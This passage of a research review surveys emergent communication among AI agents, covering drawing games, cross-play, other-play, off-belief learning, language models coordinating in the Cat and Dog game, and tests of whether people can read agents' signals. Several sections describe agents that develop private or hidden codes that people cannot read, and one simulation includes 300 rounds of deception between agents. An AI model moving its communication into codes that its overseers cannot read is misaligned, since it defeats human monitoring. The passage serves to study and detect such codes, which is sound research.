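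The probe has two weaknesses. One is that entropy doesn't depend on which digit the sender meant. If the classifier gives a drawing a 91% chance of being a 1 and a 1% chance of being each of the other digits, the entropy is 0.72 bits, whether the drawing stands for 1 or for 7. A sender that always used a plain vertical stroke for 7 would get a good score for iconicity even though its signal was arbitrary. The probability that the classifier gives to the intended digit would be a better measure.

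The other weakness is the senders' reward. After a successful message, a sender earned more if the receiver's probabilities had low entropy. The receiver and the probe are similar networks that learned from the same digits, so this reward favours drawings that score well on the probe. Some of the early resemblance may therefore result from the reward rather than from communication itself.

In a second set of simulations, Spiegel and colleagues used greyscale photographs from ten classes, including palm trees, spiders and rockets. Each sender had only three curves to draw with, too few to replicate a photograph. They call this distance between what a sender can draw and what a receiver will recognise a "signification gap". Agents that responded to drawings as they would to photographs had trouble communicating for hundreds of rounds of training, and their drawings had high entropy on the probe.

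Other agents could tell drawings from photographs and made inferences about the drawings. Let f(s, r) be how strongly drawing s triggers recognition of object r. The sender prefers drawings that look like the target and unlike everything else it might have meant:

P_send(s | r) ∝ f(s, r) / Σ f(s, r′), summed over all other objects r′.

The receiver works backwards from the drawing:

P_recv(r | s) ∝ P_send(s | r) × P(r) × P_ref(r).

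P(r) is the probability of the object before the receiver sees the drawing, and P_ref(r) is 1 divided by the average of f(s, r) over possible drawings. P_ref(r) corrects for objects that drawings rarely resemble. Early in training, for example, one agent tended to score scribbles as similar to spiders and hardly ever as similar to palm trees.

Suppose these are the only two objects, both equally likely, and the average scribble triggers "spider" with a strength of 0.5 and "palm tree" with 0.05. A new scribble triggers them with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2. A receiver that simply chose the more strongly triggered object would pick the spider. Without normalisation, the sender's formula gives 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the spider and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for the palm tree. The correction multiplies these by 2 and 20, giving 3 and about 13. The receiver should choose the palm tree, because the scribble looks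 much more like one than scribbles usually do.

An agent can't inspect its partner's network, so it uses its own responses to estimate its partner's. At the start, a sender makes ten drawings, scores them itself, and sends the best one. Spiegel and colleagues call this reasoning about how another agent sees "visual theory of mind". Agents that used it could communicate about half of the objects almost immediately, and they did worse without the correction for objects that are hard to draw. The method depends on the partners having similar vision. All these agents had the same type of network and learned from the same ten classes, so the simulations don't show how well it would work between agents that see differently.

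*Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (2019) provides similar evidence about people. It describes a computational model of human drawing with two parts, one that measures how well a drawing corresponds to an object and one that determines which information is relevant in context. The full model explained people's drawings better than versions missing one part.

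### How resemblance changes with use

When Spiegel and colleagues rewarded both agents for successful communication, the drawings in two simulations lost their resemblance to digits and became abstract symbols that still triggered the right actions. In one simulation, the agents began cooperating after 300 rounds of deception, so they started with convincing digits. In the other, they cooperated from the start, and their first drawings looked vaguely like digits. The entropy on the probe fell soon after the agents began to communicate and then rose sharply. Penalties for large or curved drawings strongly affected what the final symbols looked like.

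Spiegel and colleagues attribute the change to what the receivers saw. In these simulations, fewer and fewer agents looked at real digits, so most of the images receivers learned from were other agents' drawings. Senders then had little reason to keep their drawings close to real digits. Because cooperation and the declining share of real digits occurred together, the results don't show how much each contributed. In the simulations with photographs, half of the receivers' images were photographs throughout, and the drawings still became more abstract. But those receivers could tell drawings from photographs, so they could learn to treat the two differently.

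Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, also studied how drawings change but started with agents that could already draw. The sender sees a photograph, and the receiver sees three others, one of which shows the same class of object. The sender draws five strokes per step, for up to seven steps. After each step, the receiver either chooses a photograph or waits for more strokes. Each wait reduces the reward by 15%, so the pair gains by using as few strokes as possible.

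Qiu and colleagues distinguish three properties of the drawings. "Iconicity" is how close a drawing is to its photograph in the representations of a general-purpose vision network. They estimate it from the two agents' success with unfamiliar photographs, for which no convention exists. "Symbolicity" is how easily a newcomer can sort the drawings into classes. They measure it by retraining the last layer of VGG16 on 70% of the final drawings and testing it on the rest. "Semanticity" is whether related classes have similar drawings. They measure it by correlating distances among the drawings with distances among the class names in a language model's word vectors.

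They compared the full game with four altered versions. The table gives the share of correct choices, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Version | Training images | New images, known classes | New classes | Semanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 98% (1.0) | 70% (2.4) | 39% (3.8) | 0.43 |
| Receiver must wait for all seven steps | 86% (7) | 68% (7) | 38% (7) | 0.41 |
| Sender cannot change how it draws | 99.6% (2.4) | 72% (3.8) | 45% (4.8) | 0.36 |
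| Only one step allowed | 23% (1) | 14% (1) | 10% (1) | 0.31 |
| Unchanged sender, all seven steps | 99% (7) | 77% (7) | 48% (7) | 0.55 |

In the full game, the agents needed about five strokes for a familiar photograph and about 19 for an unfamiliar class. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a return to iconic drawing when the pair has no convention, and they compare it to what people do. The mechanism is simpler than the comparison might suggest, since the receiver waits when the new canvas looks more like the previous canvas than like any of the photographs, and the sender keeps drawing. Still, the extra strokes would be of little use if they had lost all connection with the object.

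The agents' 39% accuracy on new classes is only about six percentage points better than the 33% a receiver would get by always choosing one of the three photographs at random. Qiu and colleagues set the chance level lower, at 25%, because they count waiting as a fourth option.

The drop from 98% to 39% also exaggerates how much resemblance the drawings lost. The agents in the last row used unchanged drawings, and their success still fell from 99% to 48%, so most of the drop must come from the receiver's difficulty with unfamiliar photographs. The difference between the first and last rows, six percentage points for new images and nine for new classes, is the better estimate of lost resemblance.

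The drawings from the full game were the easiest to sort into classes, even easier than the original photographs. This shows that the pair drew each class consistently, but not that the drawings were symbols in Peirce's sense. Drawings that closely resembled their classes would also be easy to sort, as would arbitrary squiggles if each class had its own squiggle.

Semanticity fell from 0.55 for the unchanged drawings to 0.43 for those from the full game, although Qiu and colleagues write that the full game retained it better. Some of the loss seems to come from drawing fewer strokes. Semanticity was only 0.36 when the sender couldn't change its style but the receiver could answer early, so senders that adapted to short drawings may have recovered some of the semanticity lost with the missing strokes.

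The agents' drawings of rabbits converged on the long ears, and their drawings of giraffes on the neck. The sender made a tall vertical stroke even for a giraffe with its head lowered, so the stroke resembled giraffes in general but not the giraffe in the picture. For pigs, the sender drew a single line on the right, which is harder to explain by resemblance.

### How people simplify their drawings

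Hawkins and colleagues ran a similar game with 69 pairs of people. One person drew a chair so that the other could pick it out from four similar chairs, and each pair went through the same four chairs eight times. Viewers' accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, their response time fell from 12.2 to 6.8 seconds, and the drawings had fewer and fewer strokes. Practice accounted for only part of the gain in accuracy. For chairs that the pairs drew only once at the start and once at the end, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the repeated chairs.

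The drawings came to depend on the pair's shared history. Comparisons using VGG-19, a network similar to VGG16, showed that each person's successive drawings of a chair became more alike, while different people's drawings of the same chair became slightly less alike. Hawkins and colleagues also showed the drawings to people who had not played. Over the eight rounds, accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points among those who saw a single pair's drawings in their original order, but by only 5.6 among those who saw a mixture from ten pairs.

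Viewers of the mixed drawings became somewhat more accurate even as the drawings became sparser. Earlier studies had suggested that such drawings start out as icons and then "drift towards the arbitrary", but that alone should have made the later drawings much harder for viewers. The viewers' practice may have hidden some loss of resemblance, so Hawkins and colleagues also examined which parts of the chairs people continued to draw.

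For this analysis, 65 new pairs drew chairs from two fixed sets. One group of annotators painted over the part of the chair that each stroke depicted, and another painted over the parts that most distinguished each chair from the others in its set. The researchers then averaged the distinctiveness of the drawn parts. This average rose for chairs that a pair had drawn repeatedly, relative to chairs that the pair had drawn only twice. When people left out strokes, they kept those that helped to tell the chairs apart, much as the agents kept the giraffe's neck.

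The method makes it hard to detect strokes that depict nothing. As Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions*, the annotators had to match every stroke to some part of the chair before moving on. They also saw the pair's earlier drawings, so that they would recognise, for example, a lone half-circle as the top of a backrest. An arbitrary mark would therefore have counted as a part of the chair. But the requirement to match every stroke would not by itself make the matched parts more distinctive over time, so it doesn't account for the main result.

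The results for people and for Spiegel and colleagues' agents are less contradictory than they look. People drew each chair only eight times, and an hour of drawing does not change how a person sees chairs. The agents played for hundreds of rounds or more, and their vision adapted to the drawings throughout. The human experiment also used only chairs, always with the same alternatives, so it can't rule out that resemblance would disappear after much longer use. The lone half-circle suggests the resemblance could become quite weak, since a stranger might not see a chair in that drawing.

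### What a resemblance score can detect

Any automatic measure of resemblance depends on the network that processes the images. In *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, Mihai and Hare (2021) compare an automatic measure directly with people. They replaced VGG16 in some agents with the vision network of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They also tried a second loss, which compares the photograph with randomly cropped and tilted copies of the drawing. They then used CLIP to classify the object in each drawing and had six people play the game as before.

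| Agents' vision network | Added loss | CLIP, right class | People, right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| VGG16 | Perceptual loss | 24.0% | 55.6% |
| VGG16 | Cropped and tilted copies | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| CLIP | None | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Perceptual loss | 96.4% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | Cropped and tilted copies | 96.6% | 83.3% |

People chose among photographs and CLIP among class names, so scores in the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but changes within each column are informative. With the perceptual loss, switching the agents from VGG16 to CLIP raised CLIP's score by 72 percentage points and people's by only 8. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the probe favours drawings made with the same model. A researcher who had only CLIP's scores would conclude that the VGG16 drawings were mostly unrecognisable, although people matched more than half of them to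 the right class.

The bias can also enter before the measurement. In Qiu and colleagues' game, the sender first passes the photograph through a pretrained network that turns it into a sketch of its main edges, and the component that draws the strokes was trained on human drawings of photographs. VGG16 processes the receiver's visual input and is also used to measure how easily the drawings can be sorted. The drawings resemble their objects before the game begins, so the experiment can show how agents lose or preserve resemblance but not how they come to use it. Spiegel and colleagues' first simulations are better evidence of how agents come to use resemblance, because their senders had not been trained to draw and saw no pictures.

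An obvious resemblance may have nothing to do with the message. In one experiment in *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare replaced the usual perceptual loss with one that made every drawing look like the same picture of a dog, while the agents communicated about photographs of faces. The agents still succeeded, though less often than with the usual loss. The drawings would score well on any probe for resemblance to a dog, but the receiver must have relied on small differences between them. Other agents, trained on faces, kept drawing faces when shown photographs of other objects. With a vision network that favoured shape, they still found the right photograph 30% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

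A researcher can detect such cases by comparing how much each drawing resembles its own photograph with how much it resembles the others. The dog drawings would fail this test if they looked no more like one face than another. But a drawing can pass the test and still contain a hidden code. When agents have to find one photograph among 100 from ten classes, drawings that conveyed only the class would give a 10% success rate, but agents with the perceptual loss reached about 70%. Mihai and Hare leave open whether a person could interpret the additional information or whether it is a kind of hash. They propose finding out which strokes contribute to which part of the meaning. Following the method of matched pairs, a researcher could remove the strokes that make an object recognisable to people and check whether the receiver still chooses correctly.

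A rising score also doesn't mean that people would recognise the drawings. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) made a reference drawing of each target by adjusting the strokes only for perceptual similarity to the photograph, without a receiver. As more agents trained together, their drawings came closer to these references, both pixel by pixel and in another network's representations. But Kim found that even the largest groups' drawings remained "highly abstract to the human eye".

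## Pairing agents that never trained together

Without interpreting a signal at all, a researcher can find out whether it depends on an agreement within the pair by sending it to a receiver from another pair. The usual method is to train several pairs separately, often with the same program and different random seeds, and then let every sender play with every receiver. If J(i, j) is the score of the sender from pair i with the receiver from pair j, and there are S pairs, the averages to compare are

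self-play = (1 / S) × Σ J(i, i)

cross-play = (1 / (S(S − 1))) × Σ J(i, j), over all i ≠ j.

The researcher also needs to know what a receiver would score by guessing. If self-play scores are high and cross-play scores are close to chance, the pairs have learned private codes. If self-play scores are also close to chance, the agents have not learned to communicate, and the researcher can't learn anything about their signals from the comparison.

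### Structured codes and strangers

Suppose two pairs have each learned one of the 24 one-to-one codes for the red and blue circles and squares, with every code equally likely. Each object has a one in four chance of getting the same message in both codes, so a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other agree on one object in four on average, which is no better than guessing.

The average is the same if each pair learned one of the eight compositional codes, which all have perfect structure scores, and only the spread of results changes. Across the eight codes, each object gets each of the four messages twice, so two such codes still agree on an object a quarter of the time.

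| Objects the strangers get right | Any two of the 24 codes | Any two of the 8 compositional codes |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4% | 12.5% |
| Two | 25% | 25% |
| One | 33% | 0% |
| None | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Two compositional codes are more likely to be identical, but they are also more likely to fail completely. If they differ only in which letter means red, the receiver always picks an object of the right shape and the wrong colour. Cross-play success can fall below chance. Excluding cases where both pairs use the same code, average success is 22% for all 24 codes and 14% for the eight compositional ones. Structure may make a code easier to learn, but agents in cross-play have no opportunity to learn each other's code.

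All eight compositional codes refer to colour and shape, which anyone can see. An agent's failure to communicate with a partner it never trained with therefore shows that the form of the signals depends on an agreement, but doesn't show that their meaning is obscure.

### Hint-guess

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a card game in which a stranger's signal can make sense without prior agreement on its meaning. In hint-guess, each player holds five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C, and both players see both hands. The sender (the hinter) also knows which of the receiver's cards is the target, and shows the receiver one card from its own hand. The receiver (the guesser) then picks one of its own cards, and both players earn a point if that card has the target's number and letter. Picking at random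 earns 0.28 points on average, rather than 0.2, because a hand can contain several copies of the target.

A person who wants to indicate 2B will probably show a 2B or, if they don't have one, another card with a 2 or a B. To see whether agents would do the same, Ma and colleagues trained 20 pairs of agents with each of several kinds of network. They shuffled the cards in each agent's view so that no pair could base a code on the cards' positions.

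| Network | Own partner | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Recurrent | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Attention over the cards in view | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| The same, with a simpler rule for scoring actions | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Attention over the cards and the possible action | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The first four networks communicated well with the partners they had trained with, but only at about chance level with others. When Ma and colleagues averaged over the runs of a standard network, each hint was almost equally likely to lead to any guess, so every pair had a different code.

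A standard network has one output for each action, with no description of the card that the action would show or choose. The network in the last row instead takes the features of one action as input, along with the cards in view, and estimates that action's reward. It does this for every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Because an attention layer compares its inputs with one another, the network can easily learn a rule based on how similar the action's card is to the others.

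The average of 0.37 for this network is misleading because its 20 pairs had split into two groups. Agents in one group matched similar cards, while agents in the other matched cards that had as little as possible in common. With new partners from their own group, agents scored 0.77 in the first group and 0.71 in the second. When agents from different groups played together, they scored close to zero, because each picked the kind of card that the other had ruled out.

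The agents also learned more than simple matching. In one test, the hinter held 1B and 3C, and the guesser held 1B and 2A. When the target was 2A, neither of the hinter's cards resembled it. A person can reason that the hinter would have shown 1B to indicate 1B, so 3C must mean 2A. Agents that matched similar cards always showed 3C, and their partners always chose 2A. Agents that matched dissimilar cards showed 3C only 9% of the time, but their partners still found the target in more than 90% of games.

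Ma and colleagues then tested the agents with ten university students. Each student gave hints in 15 games and then guessed from another student's hints. Agents with the feedforward network and agents from the similar group also guessed from the students' hints. The students got no feedback, so they could not learn a partner's habits.

| Guesser | Score with students' hints | Same choice as the student guesser |
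|---|---|---|
| Another student | 0.75 | – |
| Agent from the similar group | 0.77 | 80.7% |
| Agent with the feedforward network | Barely above chance | 40.7% |

The agents from the similar group thus understood the students as well as other students did, without any training on human data. Some students' hints led other students to the right card less than half the time and some more than 90% of the time, and the similar group scored higher with more skilled hinters. The sample is small. The agents also only received hints, so the experiment does not show whether people would understand hints from them.

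Ma and colleagues also did not test the dissimilar group with people. But these agents scored close to zero with the similar group, whose guesses mostly matched the students', so they would almost certainly have misled people. When such an agent shows 2B, the target is probably a card with neither a 2 nor a B. Its signals follow visible features just as reliably as the similar group's do, but in the opposite direction. Cross-play within each group does not show which direction people would expect.

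In another version of the game, each player held three cards, each with a single number from 0 to 19. When the network received each number as an unrelated label, agents scored 0.81 with their partners and about chance (0.36) with strangers. When nearby numbers had similar encodings, the agents again split into two groups, and scored 0.92 and 0.93 with strangers from their own group. One group sorted both hands in the same order and matched the cards one by one, while the other reversed one of the hands. Even the same-order rule could confuse a person, because if the hinter holds 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser holds 2, 3 and 4, the agents use 2 to mean 3, although the guesser also has a 2.

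### Other-play

Changing the training objective, like changing the network design, can steer agents away from private codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study zero-shot coordination, in which agents that never trained together must cooperate at their first meeting. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

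Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. If agents that trained separately do the same, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that both can identify from the payoffs.

Other-play makes agents learn this. During training, each agent plays with a partner that uses the same strategy but under a random relabelling of the game. The method allows only symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as exchanging two levers that both pay 1 point. The agents maximise

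E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from the symmetries,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and J is their expected score. A strategy that favours one of the nine equal levers will usually fail with a relabelled partner, but the lever that pays 0.9 always works.

In the four-object game, any permutation of the messages is a symmetry. A receiver cannot learn anything from randomly permuted messages, so agents trained with other-play score 25%. Other-play prevents agents from relying on an arbitrary code, but it helps them only if the game offers another way to succeed.

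Hanabi is a card game in which players see only their partner's hand. They try to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points, and a third mistake ends the game. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random arrangement of the colours in every training game. They trained 12 agents for each method, using four network designs and three seeds.

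| Training | Own partner | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, which encouraged them to act on what they could work out from the rules. The task helped even more than other-play, and combining the two worked best.

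The 20 people who tested the agents knew Hanabi but were not experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the best agent trained with other-play and the extra task, and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. They made the third mistake in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

Other-play does not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. This code still works if the colours are exchanged, so a stranger still needs to know it. The designer also has to specify the symmetries. In hint-guess, Ma and colleagues applied other-play to the feedforward network, and the agents scored 0.35 both with their own partners and with strangers. The difference disappeared mainly because the agents communicated less well with their own partners, so a small gap between self-play and cross-play is a good sign only if both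 scores are well above chance.

### Off-belief learning and the Cat and Dog game

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's actions. The clearest example is the Cat and Dog game, in which Alice can use a light to signal which animal is present or let Bob see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

| What Alice does | What Bob does | Points |
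|---|---|---|
| Stops the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses, using the same convention | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses, without a shared convention | 10 or −10, so 0 on average |
| Signals with the light | Stops the game | 0.5 |
| Removes the barrier | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Ten pairs of agents trained by self-play all used the light. When agents from different pairs played together, they earned 10 points in about half of the pairings, where both had learned that "on" meant the same animal, and lost 10 points in the rest.

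An agent trained with off-belief learning assumes that all past actions came from a fixed strategy π₀, and that all future actions will come from π₁, the strategy it is learning. The value of its position is

V(τᵢ) = E[V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from the beliefs that π₀ implies,

where τᵢ is what agent i has seen so far and τ is a possible full history of the game. At the first level, π₀ chooses every action at random. If Alice acted at random, the light would contain no information about the animal. A guess would then be worth 0 to Bob, so he stops the game and takes 0.5. But if he can see the animal, he knows what it is regardless of why Alice removed the barrier. Alice expects Bob to act sensibly from then on, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her, stopping is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 5. She removes the barrier, and the pair earns 5 points with partners and strangers alike.

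The distinction between past and future actions is essential. If Alice expected Bob's next action to be random too, showing him the animal would waste 5 points, so she would stop the game. Agents that used this simpler form of reasoning stopped the game at their first level, and at higher levels they adopted arbitrary light signals.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single strategy for any given π₀ and level of randomness in the agent's actions. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92 with partners from their own training run and 20.85 with partners from other runs, so players can do well without conventions. The method can also add conventions gradually. A second-level agent assumes that past actions came from a first-level agent, which would tend to hint at useful cards, and each later level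 makes the same assumption about the level before it. By the fourth level, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76.

Off-belief learning is too cautious for hint-guess, where signals carry no penalty and no action reveals the target directly. Agents trained with it therefore ignored hints that the students found easy to interpret, and scored about 0.28, the same as random guessing.

### Language models in the same game

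Unlike newly initialised networks, language models have all learned from large amounts of human writing. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this shared background helps them cooperate with other models. The researchers gave the models a written description of each game, explained that their partners would be strangers, and told them to maximise their score with those partners. Some models chose each action as they played, and others wrote a program that could play both roles.

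Most models did poorly in the Cat and Dog game. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat after noting that neither convention was inherently better. GPT-5.2 then decided that a lit bulb naturally meant a dog. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal contained no information. But two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the barrier more than 95% of the time.

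Private codes were clearest among the programs, which averaged 9.75 points when the same program played both roles and −0.51 when the two programs came from different models. Some programs paired cat with "on" because they put both first in an ordering. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which paired cat with "off". Alphabetical order would not give the same pairing in every language either, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

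Hayler and colleagues renamed the light signals "red" and "blue" to test whether the models were responding to the payoffs or the wording. The GPT models then removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the whole description into German made Qwen3-14B even more likely to stop the game instead. Neither change affects which action is best, so a good score on one version of the text is weak evidence that a model understands the problem.

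GPT-5.2 did not seem to have a stable idea of which signal is natural, which might have let it cooperate with a copy of itself. When told in the prompt that its partner was an identical model, it removed the barrier in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and turned on the light for both animals in the rest.

Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the barrier to removing it 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at the highest setting tested, much less than the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86 as its reasoning effort increased.

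Short written principles helped much more. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any signalling convention that they could replace with an equivalent one, and any division of roles that they could reverse. They tested four models from different companies. Pairings of different models averaged about 2.9 points without the principles, but every pairing earned 5 points in each of its five games with them. Worked examples from other games were less reliable, and one pairing that used them still averaged −1.

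The principles also prevented useful conventions. In a version with ten rounds, players can try a signal, see the result, and keep using that signal for the rest of the game. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 95.8 points out of 100, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 82.7. With the principles, both averaged 50, the score for revealing the answer in every round. An automated search found a shorter set of principles that improved Grok's results further across the games, but neither set raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

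The models did much better at hint-guess. When they chose cards directly, they matched the students' scores and used the same strategies, including reasoning that a hint of 3C must mean 2A because a hint of 1B would have meant 1B. When they wrote programs, they instead sorted the cards or used the cards' positions, and cooperated poorly.

### Comparing players with a literal reader

If two agents score lower with partners they didn't train with, the drop shows that the pair relied on some convention, but not which one or when they used it. Hanabi allows a more direct test, which compares how often plays fail with how often a player would expect them to fail from the literal content of the hints, without considering why the partner chose them.

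*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls the average difference the convention gap and gives an example. Hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit the hints, and three of them are currently playable, one red 2 and two blue 4s. A literal reader would therefore expect playing the card to fail 62.5% of the time. If such plays fail less often, the partners' choices must have revealed more than the hints' literal content.

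Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the visible record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal effects. A gap of zero does not prove that these conditions hold, because an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe always has a gap of zero, however much its partner reveals. Pairs of rule-based agents, which mostly played safe cards, had a gap of −0.6 percentage points.

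Records of people playing with three rule-based agents include games in which only one partner expected conventions. With every agent, people played cards that a literal reader of the hints would expect to fail about 40% of the time. The plays failed 14.4% of the time with one of the two agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action, and 34.4% of the time with an agent whose hints were informative but not chosen to prompt an action. People seem to have taken similar risks with both agents, although the second agent's hints justified those risks much less.

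Fukushima and Puphal used the same calculation in October 2026 to locate the conventions behind the gaps they measured for people and for five levels of off-belief agents. At level 5, the agents had in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". Three-quarters of their gap came from playing a card immediately after a partner had hinted at its colour. If the hints conveyed only their literal meaning, such plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they failed only 0.8% of the time.

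People used this convention too. Of their hints that pointed to a card other than the one touched, the clearest examples were colour hints after which the partner immediately played a card that no hint had touched. A literal reader would expect these plays to fail 69.6% of the time, but only 5.7% did. The players' online community teaches this convention as the "finesse". The off-belief agents may have failed to develop it because their method trains them to interpret each hint through the behaviour of the level below, which lacks the convention.

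A larger gap does not mean better play, since the level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52. The size of a gap also does not show how much the players need a convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a hint about its colour, the average score fell by 2 points. The agents often played the card a turn later instead. Stopping them from ever playing a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.8 points. The agents had no chance to retrain, so these figures probably overstate how many points they would lose in the long term.

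### What strangers may have in common

If agents do well with their own partners but fail with agents they never trained with, that is good evidence of a private code, provided the test includes enough pairs. Otherwise, a few weak agents can distort the average. In the other-play study, removing the worst of the 12 agents trained by self-play with the extra task raised the average cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09.

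Success is harder to interpret because agents from separate runs may share a network design, training data, an input encoding, or a tendency of the training method, and any of these can lead them to the same arbitrary code. The self-play agent that scored 9.15 with people in Hanabi had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so most of that success evidently did not carry over to people.

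The first control is therefore to vary the network and the training program as well as the seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, did this for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They built 22 versions of the training program, which differed in network, learning schedule and other details, and trained eight seeds of each. Eleven versions produced agents good enough to compare. These agents scored 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

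This is reassuring for other-play in Yokai, but the study covers only one game and one method, and other-play already discourages many arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, agents trained with other-play but without the extra task cooperated almost perfectly when they all used the simplest network, and less well as the networks became more complex. Testing only the simplest network would have made the method look better than it is.

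Testing for a bias in the training method itself requires partners produced by other methods, as in the off-belief study's Hanabi experiments, because varying the program does not reveal such a bias.

| Agents | Strangers, same method | Partner that hints by number | Partner that hints by colour | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
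| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents did well with one another because the method consistently led them to use number hints to tell a partner which card to play. The partner that hints by colour also learned through other-play, but with an extra reward for colour hints early in training. That change alone reduced the score from about 22 points to 4. The off-belief agents coped better with unfamiliar partners, though even at level 4 they lost 7 points when paired with the imitation of human players.

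For language models, the main concern is shared training data, and choosing models from different companies does not remove it. One of Hayler and colleagues' games has two conventions worth 10 points each and a safe option worth 8. Programs from five companies' models averaged 9.53 points with one another because most of them paired the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2. This pairing follows alphabetical and numerical order, though the payoffs give no reason to prefer it. To detect such a code, a researcher can give each player its own random names for the signals. A code based on the order of the names will then fail, but a strategy based on the payoffs will still work. Shuffling the cards, as Ma and colleagues did, does the same for codes based on position.

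Agents that process images may share a pretrained vision network, so a researcher should also pair agents whose networks learned from different photographs. Even if cross-play scores remain high, the agents might all respond to the same obscure property of the pictures because any network can learn it easily. Changing one feature of the picture at a time can show whether agents from different runs respond to the same feature and whether people would notice it.

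These controls can rule out particular shared causes, but they cannot show how people would interpret a signal. Even with new seeds and shuffled cards, agents in the dissimilar group in hint-guess scored 0.71 with one another. The researchers had to compare the group's hints with the choices people would make to find that the hints were the opposite of what people would expect.

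## Testing whether outsiders can read the signals

The most direct way to find out how people would interpret a signal is to show it to people who took no part in inventing it. They can guess its meaning at first sight if its form depends on something they can perceive, as a drawn outline of a dog does, but they need examples if its form is arbitrary, even when it stands for something as visible as a colour. A researcher can let outsiders read the signals without help, let them learn from examples or feedback, or build a translator and let them read its output. These tests are easy to confuse because outsiders end up understanding the message when any of them succeeds.

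The codes for the red and blue circles and squares show how much the results can differ. Suppose a newcomer sees some of the objects with their messages and then has to interpret the messages for the rest.

| Examples seen, chosen at random | Accuracy on the rest, any of the 24 codes | Accuracy on the rest, compositional codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| One | 33% | 67% |
| Two | 50% | 83% |
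| Three | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the newcomer knows that one letter gives the colour and the other the shape. Once they learn that aa means the red circle, they can work out that bb means the blue square, because both letters and both features differ. Only ab and ba remain uncertain. Structure therefore speeds up learning but doesn't help at first sight, whereas a small drawing of each object would have worked immediately.

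With enough examples, a translator can decode any stable code with a lookup table, even if the code has no structure, as long as the translations mention whatever the messages depend on. Its success shows that the sender uses the messages consistently, but not that their form is grounded. Messages missing from the examples are a harder test, because the translator can decode them only if the code has reusable parts.

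### Reading at first sight

A test of whether people can read the signals at first sight must not give them feedback, or their later answers will reflect what they learned during the test. Even without feedback, people who read many messages in a row may notice patterns, so their first few answers are the most informative.

The researcher also has to repeat the test with messages that belong to other items, because the candidates alone can give the answer away. For example, the target may be the only ordinary picture in the set. Denamganaï turns this control into a score:

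gain = (accuracy with the right messages − accuracy with shuffled messages) / (1 − accuracy with shuffled messages).

A reader who scores 60% with the right messages and 50% with shuffled ones has a gain of 20%, because the 10-point improvement is a fifth of the 50 points between the shuffled score and a perfect score.

Some candidates should differ from the target in only one feature, because a reader who picks the red circle over a blue square may have understood only the color or only the shape.

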